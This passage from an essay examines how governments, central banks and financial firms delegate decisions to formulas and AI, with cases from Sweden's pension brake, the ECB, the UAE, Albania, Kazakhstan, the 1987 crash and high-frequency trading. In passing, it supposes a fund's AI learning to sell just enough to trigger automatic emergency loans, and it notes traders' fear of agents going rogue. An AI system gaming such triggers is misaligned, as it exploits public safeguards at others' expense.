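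In early 2022, with inflation excluding food and energy near 5% and output close to potential, the Taylor rule gave an interest rate of about 8.5%, while the Fed's rate was almost zero. The Fed had included comparisons with several rules in its reports to Congress since 2017, but it left them out in February 2022 and restored them in June, after criticism. Supporters of rules could reasonably say that the formula had shown the problem before the Fed recognized it. But inflation later fell sharply even though the Fed's rate never went above 5.5%, so following the formula exactly might have done unnecessary damage.

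Hong Kong uses a formula to set the official interest rate at which its monetary authority lends to banks overnight. The rate is 0.5 percentage points above the bottom of the Fed's target range, or an average of local market rates if that is higher. When the Fed's range was 5.25% to 5.5%, the formula gave 5.75%. This works because Hong Kong ties its currency to the dollar and has already given up an independent interest rate. A committee of people at the Fed in Washington therefore still mostly determines the rate.

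### A formula that cut Swedish pensions

Sweden's state pension is better evidence of what happens when a formula is binding. Each year the pension authority adds the estimated value of future contributions to a reserve fund, then divides the total by what the system has promised to pay. If the result, called the balance ratio, falls below 1, pensions automatically grow more slowly than usual or fall. Parliament passed this mechanism in 2001, and it needs no further vote. In the terms used for British finance, this is action within preset rules.

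The reserve fund lost about a fifth of its value in the financial crisis of 2008. At the end of that year, it held 707 billion kronor, future contributions were worth 6,477 billion, and the system had promised 7,428 billion. The balance ratio was therefore

(6,477 + 707) / 7,428 = 0.967.

In a normal year, pensions rise with average incomes, less 1.6% to pay for a higher starting pension. The income index for 2010 rose by only 0.3%. That small rise and a balance ratio of 0.967 would have cut pensions by about 4.5% in an election year (1.003 × 0.967 / 1.016 = 0.955).

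The five parties behind the pension reform agreed to change the formula before it took effect. The new version used the fund's average value over three years instead of its latest value. That average was about 821 billion kronor because the two earlier years had been good. The balance ratio became 0.983 and the cut became about 3%. The government also reduced taxes for pensioners, which offset much of the loss for many of them. Pensions fell again in 2011, by 4.3%, and in 2014, by 2.7%. Parliament then softened the mechanism again. Since 2017, only a third of any shortfall has counted in a given year, so a ratio of 0.97 has the effect of 0.99.

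The formula still had an effect. Pensions fell in three years without any politician proposing a cut, and in better years the mechanism raised them faster than incomes until they had caught up. No party wanted to abolish it, but the parties renegotiated its terms as soon as it called for cuts. The German parliament did something similar in 2009, when it ruled out any fall in pensions even if its own formula required one.

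Sweden could easily reverse its delegation, at least in part, because the formula was public, officials could calculate in advance what each change would do, and parliament needed no supplier's permission. The parties that wrote the formula were also still in office and able to agree. A ministry that bought a learned model from an outside company would have few of these advantages, and might have the legal power to change the system within months without having anyone who knew how to do it.

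An automatic mechanism was partly meant to stop politicians from putting off unpopular decisions. Easy reversal undermines that purpose, because voters who have seen parliament change the formula under pressure have good reason to demand another change.

### Machine learning at the European Central Bank

Central banks now use far more complex algorithms than Taylor's, but give them less authority than Sweden gave its pension formula. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the European Central Bank (ECB) has used since the end of 2022. The model, a quantile regression forest, estimates where inflation is heading and how far it might deviate from that path. It uses 60 variables, including wages, costs, financial conditions and the prices that firms expect to charge.

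The forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree is built from a different random part of the data and sorts past periods into groups by conditions such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%. To make a forecast, the model finds the groups that match current conditions and uses the inflation that followed in those past periods. An ordinary forest reports only the average, while a quantile forest also reports the spread, for example that inflation was below 2.2% in 16% of the comparable cases and above 2.8% in another 16%. If the ECB's official projection is 2.1%, these figures suggest that inflation could well turn out higher.

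In 2025 the model gave such warnings for the second and fourth quarters, when most or all of its range lay above the official projections. Both times, inflation excluding food and energy came in 0.2 percentage points above the projections. When the model showed little risk, the projections were closer to the outcome. This is encouraging, but there were only two warnings, and random guesses would get both right a quarter of the time. The model also had an advantage because staff update it several times a quarter, while the official projections appear once a quarter. Economists at the ECB made the comparison, and two of them helped develop the model.

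The model serves as decision support, because its output passes through several groups of people before it can affect an interest rate. Staff use it to help produce the short-term inflation forecast and assess the risks around it. They combine it with other models and with a survey of staff, which adds human judgement. The Governing Council, which consists of the ECB's executive board and the heads of the national central banks, then sets rates by discussion and vote.

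Even so, the model could acquire some of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. Arce and colleagues suggest that it may reduce the need for expert judgement that compensated for the limits of older models. If staff stop making those adjustments, the Council will have fewer independent judgements to compare with the model's output. The model also uses 60 variables and many trees, so Council members can't check its output by hand, whereas they could check the Taylor rule's.

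### Half of government in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most ambitious plan to hand government work to AI. In April 2026, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to AI agents within two years. The purpose was "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. Taken literally, that would be more delegation than any survey of firms has found.

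The UAE government has clearly told officials to adopt AI, but has published less about what the AI may decide. Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework* reports that the Cabinet made each minister or agency head responsible for a team that must convert at least half of that body's services and operations to AI. The Cabinet also approved a first list of services and the training of 80,000 employees. In November it adopted a formal strategy, which Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) reports in the state news agency's words. The target was now for "models supported by Agentic AI" to cover 50% of operations, services and procedures. That wording could include services in which an official approves each decision on an AI agent's advice.

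The systems the government has described so far mostly assist its staff. It launched its first four agents in May. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes a procurement agent that supports purchasing teams, a tax agent that helps verify data and review returns, and a customer-service agent that finds information for staff who answer enquiries. The fourth agent manages IT services as well as assisting technicians, so it may act without approval on some matters. The ministry for Cabinet affairs was also using about 140 AI assistants, its minister said in Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026). In June, 50 federal bodies began 90-day efforts to build their own agents, according to Middle East AI News. A public assistant called Mira, due in March 2027, will let people request government services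 in their own words.

The project expanded to economic policy in August, when more than 100 officials attended a workshop to launch work on strategy and policy under the principle "Human leads, AI enables", according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The Cabinet has since approved a system of 32 AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal and make recommendations, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. This is decision support, but ministers who receive 32 assessments of every item may not question many of them. At the same meeting, the Cabinet approved a system for issuing its decisions with the help of AI, "within a governed framework". The AI's role could range from drafting the text of decisions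 to settling routine ones between meetings.

The UAE's 50% target doesn't show how much decision-making the government delegates, because it is measured in procedures rather than decisions. A ministry would meet the target if agents drafted the letters in half of its procedures and officials still decided every case.

Some of the other goals are hard to interpret. The plan that the Cabinet affairs minister presented in May included a 100% improvement in the accuracy and quality of decisions. If this means doubling the share of correct decisions, it is possible only if no more than half are correct today. The November strategy lowered the figure to 90%, which has the same problem. The May plan also aimed to make complex decisions ten times as fast, while the November strategy aimed to halve the time needed for government operations and for developing strategies.

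The government has been open about wanting to lead. The April announcement called the plan a world first, and the Cabinet affairs minister said he was confident that the country would exceed the target. The minister for AI, Omar Sultan Al Olama, said that early adopters would lead international rankings of governance and competitiveness, and governments that fell behind would risk a widening gap in capability. He offered no measure of this competitive penalty between states.

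The plan could spread delegation without proof of gain, even though a government that wants to be first can't be imitating another government's delegation. The prime minister said that he would judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopted the technology, which gives a minister a reason to keep an agent even if staff find that it makes too many mistakes. The plan also promises phased introduction with continuous assessment, but this would help only if ministers can report a failure without being marked down for it.

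Outside suppliers may make the project harder to undo. Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that 17 national and international technology companies have joined FedAI, the government's shared platform for building and running agents. The government wants at least 90% of its agent systems to run on its own secure infrastructure. That protects its data and makes it harder for a supplier to cut off service, but it doesn't end the stacked delegation that Park describes.

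### Albania's virtual minister

Albania gave an AI system a grander title with much less substance. Diella began in January 2025 as an assistant that helped people use the government's website. In September, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that it would become a minister responsible for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. He promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible", DW reported.

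Diella has no legal authority of its own. The president's decree on the new cabinet put Rama in charge of the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, and DW describes Diella as an entity with no legal existence. AI World notes that the constitution's rules on appointing ministers don't mention AI. Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* reports that the opposition objected to the decree. If Diella ever chose a contractor, Rama would presumably be responsible for the choice, although Diella was meant to prevent corruption in his own government's spending.

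More than a year later, Diella was not yet deciding contracts. When Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement in November 2026, he said that the government was ready to start building the electronic system for it and that Diella was still being prepared to offer solutions at each stage. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, states that technology will support every step while people continue to make the decisions. 24 Orë's *Rama*, a news report from the same month, states that he is aiming for procurement carried out entirely through AI. The two descriptions may refer to different stages, or the government may not have decided between them.

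The timetable is also vague. In the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year. According to the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), the use of AI will start "within autumn".

The planned system, Diella, would do useful clerical work by assembling a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect certificates before bidding. It would also oversee the technical specifications, price ceilings and evaluation of bids. These tasks could carry a lot of authority even if an official signs every contract. For example, a road specification that requires ten years of experience with a rare kind of asphalt may leave only one possible winner before anyone reads a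 bid.

Judging by Rama's own figures, it will be hard to tell whether Diella helps. He said contracts awarded by direct negotiation, without a competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest full year. In 2025, 23% of Albanian contracts attracted only one bid, against 32.3% in the European Union. If these figures are right, procurement improved a great deal under human officials, and a later improvement might just continue the trend. The figures also don't capture the most damaging kind of corruption, in which bidders secretly agree on a winner but still appear to compete.

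Rama calls the system unique well beyond Albania and wants it to be a model of innovation for the region. He also has a more practical motive, because Albania is trying to join the European Union and must bring its procurement up to EU standards. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, this is pressure from a powerful partner, which explains why Albania wants cleaner procurement but not why it needed a virtual minister.

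Diella, Albania's virtual minister, can't be more trustworthy than the people who control it. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which relays findings from a network of investigative journalists, reports that the agency behind Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders. Start Magazine's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI* describes lawsuits and corruption investigations involving Diella's creators. Investigations don't prove guilt, but these point to a weakness in the promise of incorruptibility, because somebody can bribe the person who sets an algorithm's criteria even if the algorithm itself won't take a bribe.

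### A vote on the board of Kazakhstan's sovereign fund

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's state fund with large stakes in the country's oil, rail and uranium companies, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board as a voting member. The fund had trained SKAI on Kazakh law and on the fund's own documents since 2008, including earlier board decisions. The training data therefore contained much more information about what the board had decided than about whether those decisions were good.

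The legal standing of SKAI's vote is doubtful, because Kazakhstan's general company law reserves board seats for natural persons. The vote would need some special provision to count in a dispute. If a court struck out a decision that had passed by one vote on those grounds, SKAI's role at the fund would be only advisory.

Even a valid vote may rarely change the outcome. Suppose eight people sit on a board with SKAI, and each votes independently. If each is equally likely to vote for or against a proposal, they split four to four 27% of the time, and SKAI's vote decides the outcome. But board members usually agree. If each has a 90% chance of supporting a proposal, they tie about once in 200 proposals. SKAI is more likely to influence the board through the analysis it supplies before the vote, which it could do just as well without a seat. Minutes that recorded how often members changed their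 minds after reading its analysis would be much better evidence of delegation than its title of director.

President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev had said a month earlier that Kazakhstan should become a fully digital country within three years, so the appointment fitted a national campaign. There were also precedents abroad. A Hong Kong investment firm announced in 2014 that an algorithm had joined its board, and a large Abu Dhabi company gave an AI system an observer seat in 2024. Samruk-Kazyna may have been copying these companies, responding to the president, or both.

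### Must authorities keep up with the firms they supervise?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024) and related articles, Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that financial authorities will have little choice but to adopt AI. Their argument starts from the firms that authorities supervise and doesn't depend on rivalry between governments.

In a crisis, each bank or fund must choose whether to keep lending and trading or to sell and hoard cash. Staying calm is profitable if others do the same, but if others are about to run, the first to sell gets the best price. AI systems can work out what others are likely to do and act on it very quickly, so a crisis that used to take days or weeks might take minutes or hours. An authority that needs a weekend to gather data and agree on emergency loans would act too late to prevent the damage. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore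 want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms. They also want emergency lending that starts automatically when certain conditions arise, which would be delegation in the strict sense.

The point about speed is convincing even without AI. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion, mostly with phones and computers, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next morning. Regulators closed it on 10 March. The bank had failed to arrange enough emergency borrowing from the Fed in advance, and couldn't move the necessary securities in time. Regular practice at moving the securities might have solved that problem, but a cleverer model at the Fed would not have.

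This suggests a gap in the argument, which shows only that authorities need a response ready before a crisis begins. That response could be a fixed formula. For example, a central bank could promise to lend any solvent bank up to 80% of the value of securities it has already deposited there. The promise works however fast a crisis moves, and officials can inspect it beforehand. A learned model would be worth the added risk only if it could recognise dangerous situations that no simple trigger covers. Severe crises are rare and differ from one another, so the model would have few examples to learn from, as Danielsson and Uthemann themselves stress.

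Automatic lending also changes how firms behave. If a fund knows that cheap loans arrive whenever prices fall by 10%, it can safely borrow more in good times, and its AI system could learn to sell just enough to trigger the loans. Officials who keep some discretion can refuse to reward this, but then nobody can be sure that help will come. This trade-off is familiar from older debates over rules and discretion, but here there is less time to decide.

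There is little sign so far that the pressure Danielsson and Uthemann describe has forced authorities to delegate. In the Cambridge survey, central banks and regulators were well behind financial firms in adopting AI, and the Bank of England used AI to support decisions that people still made. Slow adoption doesn't refute Danielsson and Uthemann, who were writing about what authorities ought to do before it is too late, but it does count against the stronger claim that supervisors automatically follow the firms they supervise. That claim would be more plausible if, among authorities with similar budgets, those whose banks had automated the most were the first to adopt automatic lending or monitoring.

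## Automated trading from 1987 to 2026

Delegation is easier to study in securities markets than in government offices, because exchanges record every order and losses show up quickly. Algorithms now make the trading decisions that are too fast for people, who still make most of the slower decisions about how much to invest and in what. In the 1980s, some investors used a formula for some of these slower decisions, and it failed its first serious test in October 1987.

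### Portfolio insurance

Portfolio insurance was a formula for selling as prices fell and buying as they rose. It was meant to let a pension fund profit from a rising market while limiting its losses in a falling one. Suppose a fund has $100 million and never wants to have less than $80 million. A simple version of the rule keeps three times the difference in shares and the rest in cash. In millions of dollars,

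shares = 3 × (total value − 80).

The fund starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the shares are worth $54 million and the whole fund $94 million. The rule now allows only 3 × 14 = $42 million in shares, so the fund sells $12 million. After another 10% fall it sells a further $8.4 million.

Most portfolio insurers did this by selling stock index futures instead of shares, because futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. An index future is a contract on the value of a basket of shares. A fund that has sold one gains when the index falls, which offsets the loss on the shares it still owns. In October 1987 one contract covered about $150,000 of shares, so the fund above would have sold about 80.

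Despite the name, no insurer promised to pay for losses. The protection depended on finding buyers each time prices fell. If prices dropped by a third before the fund could trade, it would already be at its $80 million minimum.

After the crash, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission. It reported that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares by October 1987, and that the total had more than quadrupled that year. Pension fund managers who adopted the strategy typically put more of their funds' money into shares because they expected to be able to sell quickly.

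This growth is poor evidence that the formula worked. Share prices rose through the first eight months of 1987, so the formula required little selling. Managers might have been copying each other or responding to good salesmanship, and the formula would have looked just as successful.

### The crash of October 1987

The fall began on Wednesday 14 October, after bad trade figures and a proposal in Congress to end tax benefits for company takeovers. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%. After a fall of that size, the typical formula required selling more than 20% of a portfolio. The lowest estimate of the value of insured portfolios was $60 billion, so the insurers should have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion. One fund that had followed its adviser's instructions exactly learned over the weekend that it should sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday.

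Other traders could work out roughly what the formulas required. Some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices once the insurers had finished selling. The predictable instructions gave these traders a way to profit at the delegators' expense. In the quantity game described earlier, by contrast, a firm gained by letting its rival see an aggressive instruction, because the rival then produced less.

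On Monday 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index fell 22.6%. Portfolio insurers sold futures equivalent to $4 billion of shares, over 40% of the futures volume excluding the exchange's own market makers. Three of them also sold just under $2 billion of shares directly. The Brady Commission concluded that the news had triggered the fall, and that "mechanical, price-insensitive selling" by insurers and a few mutual funds had then kept it going. The insurers' formulas called for sales of $20 billion to $30 billion over the few days of the crash, while the New York Stock Exchange traded only $21 billion on Monday, a record.

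The formula made sense for one fund when few others used it, but it couldn't work for all of them at once because each assumed that someone else would be buying. A trial on a single fund would not have revealed this problem.

The futures regulator, the CFTC, was less convinced that the formulas had caused the crash. It argued that the theory of a downward spiral between futures and shares rested on assumptions that might not match how people traded (CFTC, 1988). In its view, any such spiral was at most a brief and limited adjustment after investors changed their minds about what shares were worth. The CFTC had some reason to defend the market it supervised. But Tokyo and London also fell by almost 15% overnight after Monday's crash, and portfolio insurers accounted for only about $6 billion of the roughly $41 billion traded in New York shares and Chicago index futures that day. Their selling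 very probably made the fall faster and deeper, but nobody can say how much of the 22.6% it caused.

People held back some of the selling. One institution sold 13 batches of shares worth almost $100 million each, then stopped at about two o'clock on Monday afternoon. Across the industry, actual sales were a small fraction of what the models required. Some managers presumably overrode the formula and others couldn't trade fast enough. Those who kept their shares were fortunate, because the Dow passed its 1987 peak within two years.

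Most clients gave up portfolio insurance soon after the 1987 crash, making it one of the clearest cases of delegation being undone. The reversal was easy because a pension fund only had to end a contract and go back to holding shares, which it still knew how to do, and stopping gave its rivals no advantage. Similar rules survive in some investment products and in funds that cut their holdings when markets become volatile.

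In 1988 American exchanges also adopted circuit breakers, which interrupt this kind of selling by halting trading after a large fall. Under the current rules, a 7% drop in the S&P 500 before 3:25 p.m. automatically stops share trading for 15 minutes, which gives people time to think.

### Why firms race for speed

Portfolio insurance spread with little sign that funds were worse off for refusing it. High-frequency trading, in which computers send and cancel orders within tiny fractions of a second, puts much more pressure on traders to adopt it. A model published in 2015 by the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim explains why.

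Suppose a trading firm offers to sell 1,000 shares in London at £10.00. A price change in Chicago, which everyone can see, makes the shares worth £10.03. Until the firm cancels its offer, anybody can buy the shares and make £30. The firm tries to cancel, other firms try to buy, and the exchange processes their messages one at a time in the order they arrive. Profiting from an out-of-date quote in this way is called latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a computer responds.

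Say there are 100 such opportunities a day, worth £3,000 in total, and two equally fast firms win half each. A faster data line costs £300 a day and lets its owner win every race against a slower firm. One firm's daily earnings are then:

| | Rival keeps the old line | Rival buys the faster line |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the old line | £1,500 | £0 |
| Firm buys the faster line | £2,700 | £1,200 |

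Each firm does better by buying the line, whatever its rival does. When both buy it, they split the same £3,000 as before and each is £300 worse off. They face the same choice next year, when a faster line is available. This is another prisoner's dilemma, but a firm that doesn't buy when its rival does loses everything it earned from the races.

The waste grows if new firms can enter. If N equally fast firms compete for a total prize P and each spends c on speed, each earns P/N − c. Firms keep entering until this reaches zero, at N = P/c. In the example, this happens at ten firms, which together spend the whole £3,000 prize on speed.

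If one of five equally fast firms posts a quote, the other four try to trade against it when it goes out of date. The firm that posted it has only a one in five chance of cancelling in time. To cover these losses, it sells at a slightly higher price and buys at a slightly lower one. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, is a cost to everyone else who trades, including investors.

Budish, Cramton and Shim checked the model against trading in Chicago index futures and a New York fund that tracks the same index. As firms got faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. In 2010 a company opened a cable between Chicago and New Jersey that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip for data from 16 to 13 milliseconds. Within a few years microwave links had cut it to below 9, which made the cable too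 slow to compete.

### Measuring the races in London

Normal market data don't show these races because they leave out orders that arrive too late. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, identified the losing orders from the messages that firms exchange with the London Stock Exchange. The FCA used its legal powers to obtain records of about 2.2 billion messages, including failed attempts to trade and to cancel orders. The records cover the 350 largest British listed companies for 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

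The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went after the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The second message also had to arrive too soon to be a reaction to the first, which meant within the time the exchange took to process the first message, typically about 150 millionths of a second, plus the 29 millionths that the fastest firms needed to respond.

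Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, about one a minute. The first success and the first failure were on average 79 millionths of a second apart, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 millionths, in which light travels 1.5 to 3 kilometres. In about 4% of races, the winner's message reached the exchange after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

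Races in one of the largest companies' shares took up about 0.04 seconds of an average day in total. About 22% of the money traded in these companies' shares changed hands in races.

The average race was worth only about £2, and around a fifth of races lost money when measured a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or £50 on a trade of £1 million, and that removing them would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. They put the annual total at about £60 million in Britain and $5 billion across the world's share markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion under different definitions of a race. The worldwide figure is less certain than the British one because it depends on other exchanges resembling London in 2015. It also leaves out bonds, currencies and futures, where firms race too.

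Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. This fits the model, in which the fastest firms take turns winning and slower ones hardly ever win. The study does not show how much each firm spent on speed, so it can't confirm that this spending used up the whole prize. With so few serious competitors, the winners may well have kept some of it.

### Could a person compete?

A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to something on a screen, which is about 3,000 times the average gap between winner and loser in the London races. For this one decision, even a person who always chose correctly, however well trained, would lose every race to a computer that was running and connected.

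Even an algorithm that responds in a thousandth of a second would lose most races to trade first. An order that arrives a few millionths of a second sooner can win the race, but it does not make the price more accurate. Automation has brought wider benefits, however. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic markets clearly reduced the cost of trading, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Firms then still measured their speed in thousandths of a second or more, so investors seem to have got most of the benefit before trading reached its present speed.

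The penalty for being slow also depends on why someone trades. People who quoted prices for a living on trading floors had to automate or leave, because faster traders could trade against any quote they were slow to update. A pension fund that buys shares to hold for ten years can still decide by committee, because it loses only about £50 on each £1 million it trades.

An exchange could end the race for speed by changing how it matches orders, whereas a trading firm cannot end it by slowing down. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and matching them all at a single price. Firms that reacted within the same interval would have to compete on price. Traders would still need algorithms, since a person would usually miss the first auction after news broke. The fastest firms, and the companies that sell them data and connections,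 profit from the present system and have good reason to oppose the change.

### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Two accidents show how hard it is to override algorithms at these speeds. On 6 May 2010 an American fund manager used an algorithm to sell about $4.1 billion of index futures. It was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Fast traders were passing contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. Index futures fell by more than 5% in under five minutes.

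The exchange's software then stopped futures trading for five seconds, a decision no person had time to make, and prices began to recover. Many firms' systems had also paused automatically so that staff could assess what was happening, but this removed buyers when they were most needed, and a few shares briefly traded at one cent. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. They could reverse these trades only because the rules allowed it and all the trades were on record. Prosecutors later charged a trader in London with placing fake orders that day, so the $4.1 billion sale may not have been the only cause.

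Knight Capital, one of the largest American share-trading firms, had plenty of staff able to intervene. On 1 August 2012 it started using new software, but a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. The old program on that server mishandled new customer orders and kept buying and selling without detecting that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes Knight made over 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million.

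Knight's employees soon saw that something was wrong but didn't know which program was responsible. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to malfunction in the same way. Investors rescued the firm within days, and a rival soon agreed to merge with it. Knight's staff had the authority to override the algorithm, but they needed a limit that would have cut the orders off automatically, or a single switch to stop everything before anyone had found the cause.

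### How much of trading is automated now

Nearly all trading in the main financial markets is electronic, but people still decide some of it, as when someone buys shares on a phone. Common estimates attribute about half of American share trading to high-frequency firms. In the London data for 2015, 22% of trading took place in races. Nobody could win a race by hand, so algorithms must have made at least one side of those trades, which suggests a minimum for their share of trading that year. Slower algorithms handle much of the rest, for example by dividing a pension fund's large order into small pieces.

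These figures seem to contradict the Financial Times report of November 2026, summarised by 凤凰网, that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. Banks such as JPMorgan have used algorithms to carry out orders for years. In 2017 JPMorgan began using a machine-learning system called LOXM to execute clients' share orders in Europe. If a client decides to sell a million shares, LOXM chooses when to send each piece of the order and at what price. Citadel's sister company, Citadel Securities, is one of the largest automated market makers in the United States. The report is therefore plausible only if it refers to choosing investments, or to newer systems such as AI agents.

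Read that way, it agrees with most other recent accounts. *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed firms regularly use generative AI but give it little autonomy. Traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cited the danger of an agent going rogue and the value of human relationships. They have an obvious interest in that answer, though relationships do matter where dealers still negotiate large trades with each other. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes large banks putting agents to work in trading and treasury departments. An agent can do a lot of work on a trading desk, such as checking documents or preparing analysis, without choosing what to buy.

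### Bridgewater's machine-learning fund

Bridgewater, a large American hedge fund firm, is the hardest of the four to reconcile with the report. In July 2024 it launched a fund with nearly $2 billion that bases its decisions primarily on machine learning, according to Hedgeweek. The Wealth Advisor reported that AI drove everything from the original idea to the executed trade, while people controlled risk and had a "kill switch". Bridgewater writes on its page *AIA Labs* that its AI systems "now manage billions of dollars". HedgeCo.Net's *Bridgewater* puts the strategy at more than $5 billion.

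A Bridgewater legal disclosure describes the role of AI more precisely than the publicity does. The firm tells investors that AI tools generate the fund's "investment logic", which the fund then implements. This means AI can help write the rules for investing without choosing each trade as it happens. Bridgewater will use AI tools directly for investment decisions only after determining that the use, the oversight and the risks are consistent with its obligations to the fund.

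This would make the Financial Times report narrowly accurate, but it doesn't mean people make the fund's decisions. If staff approve an AI-written bond-buying rule in March, and the fund follows it until June without anyone approving the individual trades, the fund has delegated those trades. Bridgewater's public statements don't show whether a manager considers each trade before the fund places it.

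They also do not show whether the fund beats human investors. Bridgewater's chief executive said that the technology had produced "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do", AI Street reports. Alpha is return beyond what a fund would earn from its market risk alone. Returns uncorrelated with those of the human managers help spread risk, but they can still be lower. The fund's growth from $2 billion to $5 billion could come largely from new clients, perhaps attracted by the publicity. The fund's head, Greg Jensen, was also an early investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, Fortune (2024) reports, and the fund planned to use models from both companies.

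Citadel takes the opposite position in public. According to AI Street, one of its executives said the firm doesn't want portfolio managers "offloading their human investment judgment to AI", and its founder, Ken Griffin, doubts that AI will produce market-beating returns. Citadel charges high fees for its human managers' judgement, so it has a commercial interest in doubting AI, just as Bridgewater has one in being enthusiastic about it. Citadel's position would become expensive to maintain if AI clearly outperformed people at choosing investments and clients could see it. So far there is no public sign that Citadel has lost business because of its position.

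### Why execution is easier to delegate than judgement

A firm can quickly find out whether an execution algorithm works by comparing the price it got with the market price a few seconds later, and it can repeat the test thousands of times a day. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former co-head of the computer-driven fund manager Renaissance Technologies, as saying that its approach was right 50.75% of the time. If trades are independent and of equal size, it takes about 18,000 of them to distinguish that success rate from coin flips with reasonable confidence. A fast trading firm could collect that many in a day, while an investor who makes 50 big decisions a year would need more than 350 years.

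The goal of executing a trade is easy to specify, and a firm can limit its losses in advance by capping the size of an order or the price it will accept. Choosing investments raises less settled questions, such as how much risk a pension fund should take for a possible gain in 20 years. Economic conditions also change, and a model trained on two decades of low inflation has little data on other conditions.

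A firm loses very little by waiting for a person to make a decision that is not urgent. A bond that a fund plans to hold for six months will usually be almost as good a purchase after an hour's discussion, whereas an opportunity to buy at an out-of-date quote disappears in less than a thousandth of a second. Firms can therefore leave investment decisions to people without much competitive disadvantage, even if they have automated every later step.

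Renaissance and other computer-driven funds, however, have let models choose investments for decades, mostly by making many small bets whose results they could check quickly. Whether firms delegate a decision therefore seems to depend more on how fast they get feedback than on whether the decision counts as execution or investment.

Choosing investments by algorithm also raises the Bank of England's concern about many systems moving money at the same time. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes crowding, in which many computer-driven funds hold similar positions and lose money together. Its example is the summer of 2025, when funds that buy some shares and bet against others lost an estimated 4% in less than two months while the wider market rose by 8%. Funds that rely on the same few language models could crowd more quickly.

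Firms may also delegate more judgement than their policies suggest. Griffin said in 2026 that Citadel's AI agents do in hours or days what employees with doctorates do in weeks or months (Morgan, *Tale of two halves*). A portfolio manager who receives months of analysis within hours has little time to check it, much like the shop manager with 4,000 orders to approve in an hour. In February, people in the industry said that established controls were under strain as agents moved into core processes, according to *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026).

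## Pricing algorithms in airlines, fuel and housing

In securities trading, a firm that reacts too slowly loses money to faster rivals. Sellers of flights, petrol and rented homes also use pricing algorithms, but a rival's algorithm doesn't always hurt a seller who doesn't use one, and can even help if it leads the rival to charge more.

### When to refuse a cheap booking

Airlines were early to automate pricing decisions. Holidaymakers tend to book early at low fares, while business travellers book late and pay more, so an airline that sells each seat to the first customer who asks may have none left for business travellers. *Revenue Management in the Hotel Industry* (Hawkins and Chen, 2014) recounts that in 1972 Littlewood, an analyst at the British Overseas Airways Corporation, proposed that airlines should maximise revenue instead of passenger numbers. The resulting method is called yield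 management.

Littlewood's rule is to hold a seat back if the chance of selling it later at the high fare exceeds the ratio of the low fare to the high one. If D is the number of late customers, the airline holds back a kth seat when

P(D ≥ k) > low fare / high fare.

Suppose a plane has 100 seats, early customers pay a discount fare of $99, late customers pay $220, and the number of late customers is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 49. The chance that at least 27 late customers appear is 23/50, or 46%, so the 27th seat held back for them is worth 0.46 × $220 = $101 on average, which is more than $99. The 28th is worth only $97. The airline therefore holds back 27 seats and sells up to 73 at the discount.

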